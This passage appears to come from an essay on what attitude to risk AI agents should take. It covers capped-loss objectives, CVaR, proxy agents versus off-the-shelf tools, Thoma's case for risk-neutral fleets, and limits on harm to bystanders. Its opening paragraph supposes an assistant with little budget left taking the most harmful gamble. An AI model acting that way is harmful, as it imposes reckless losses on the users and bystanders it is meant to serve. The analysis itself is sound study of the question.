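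The result holds for an agent that knows all the probabilities, plans perfectly, and has an objective that caps its losses at its budget. A developer who controls the training reward can remove the cap by deducting the full 100 when the episode ends. Removing the cap is harder if the agent's only stake is a bank balance or a salary. The result also supports Forethought's point that an AI with little left to lose is dangerous, since the assistant takes the most harmful gamble when its budget is nearly gone.

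### Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

Two people with the same beliefs and values can reasonably make different choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The popular restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that plans their evenings needs to know about this difference.

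The two models for such an assistant are the proxy agent and the off-the-shelf tool. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly restricts the attitude to risk, and the user picks a suitable tool, much as an investor picks a cautious or an adventurous fund.

The proxy model allows for individual differences, but it needs good data. Actual behaviour is a more valid measure of people's risk attitudes than hypothetical choices, and general self-reports are more reliable than preferences between lotteries. The best available data are therefore fairly coarse, and Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude. This counts against Majumdar and Pavone's idea of fitting a detailed risk measure to a person's choices.

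Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the report, points out that developers have their own reasons to limit the options, because an agent with a reckless attitude can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts on behalf of its individual user or of those who control many such agents, such as designers and regulators. A user who faces one choice at a time may reasonably be risk-averse, but a designer faces thousands of similar choices at once. Thoma argues that each agent should then be risk-neutral, because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

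An agent that minimises 5% CVaR refuses a single coin toss that loses $100 or gains $110, but it would accept about 1,900 independent tosses as a package. Ten thousand tosses gain $50,000 on average and have only about a one-in-a-million chance of an overall loss. An AI with Forethought's utility function and θ = 0.01 would refuse even those 10,000 tosses. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because nobody can talk the AI out of its caution by arguing that the bet will be repeated. But this caution would be expensive for a company whose agents make thousands of small decisions, so the company would have to design the AI's pay to make it risk-neutral about the company's money.

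Thoma's argument is strongest for small, independent risks. A flaw shared by a whole fleet, as in the earlier example, gives the designer more reason for caution than any single user has. Agents can also change each other's risks. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma notes that when self-driving cars interact, a regulator can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everyone, whereas an individual has to treat the other cars' behavior as fixed.

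It also matters who bears the loss. Kate's assistant can safely copy her attitude to risk because only her dinner is at stake. But a passenger's taste for risk doesn't justify exposing a cyclist to more danger. For self-driving cars, it would be sensible for a regulator to limit the harm to others across the whole fleet, and for each passenger to choose, within that limit, between a reliable route and one that is usually faster but sometimes congested.
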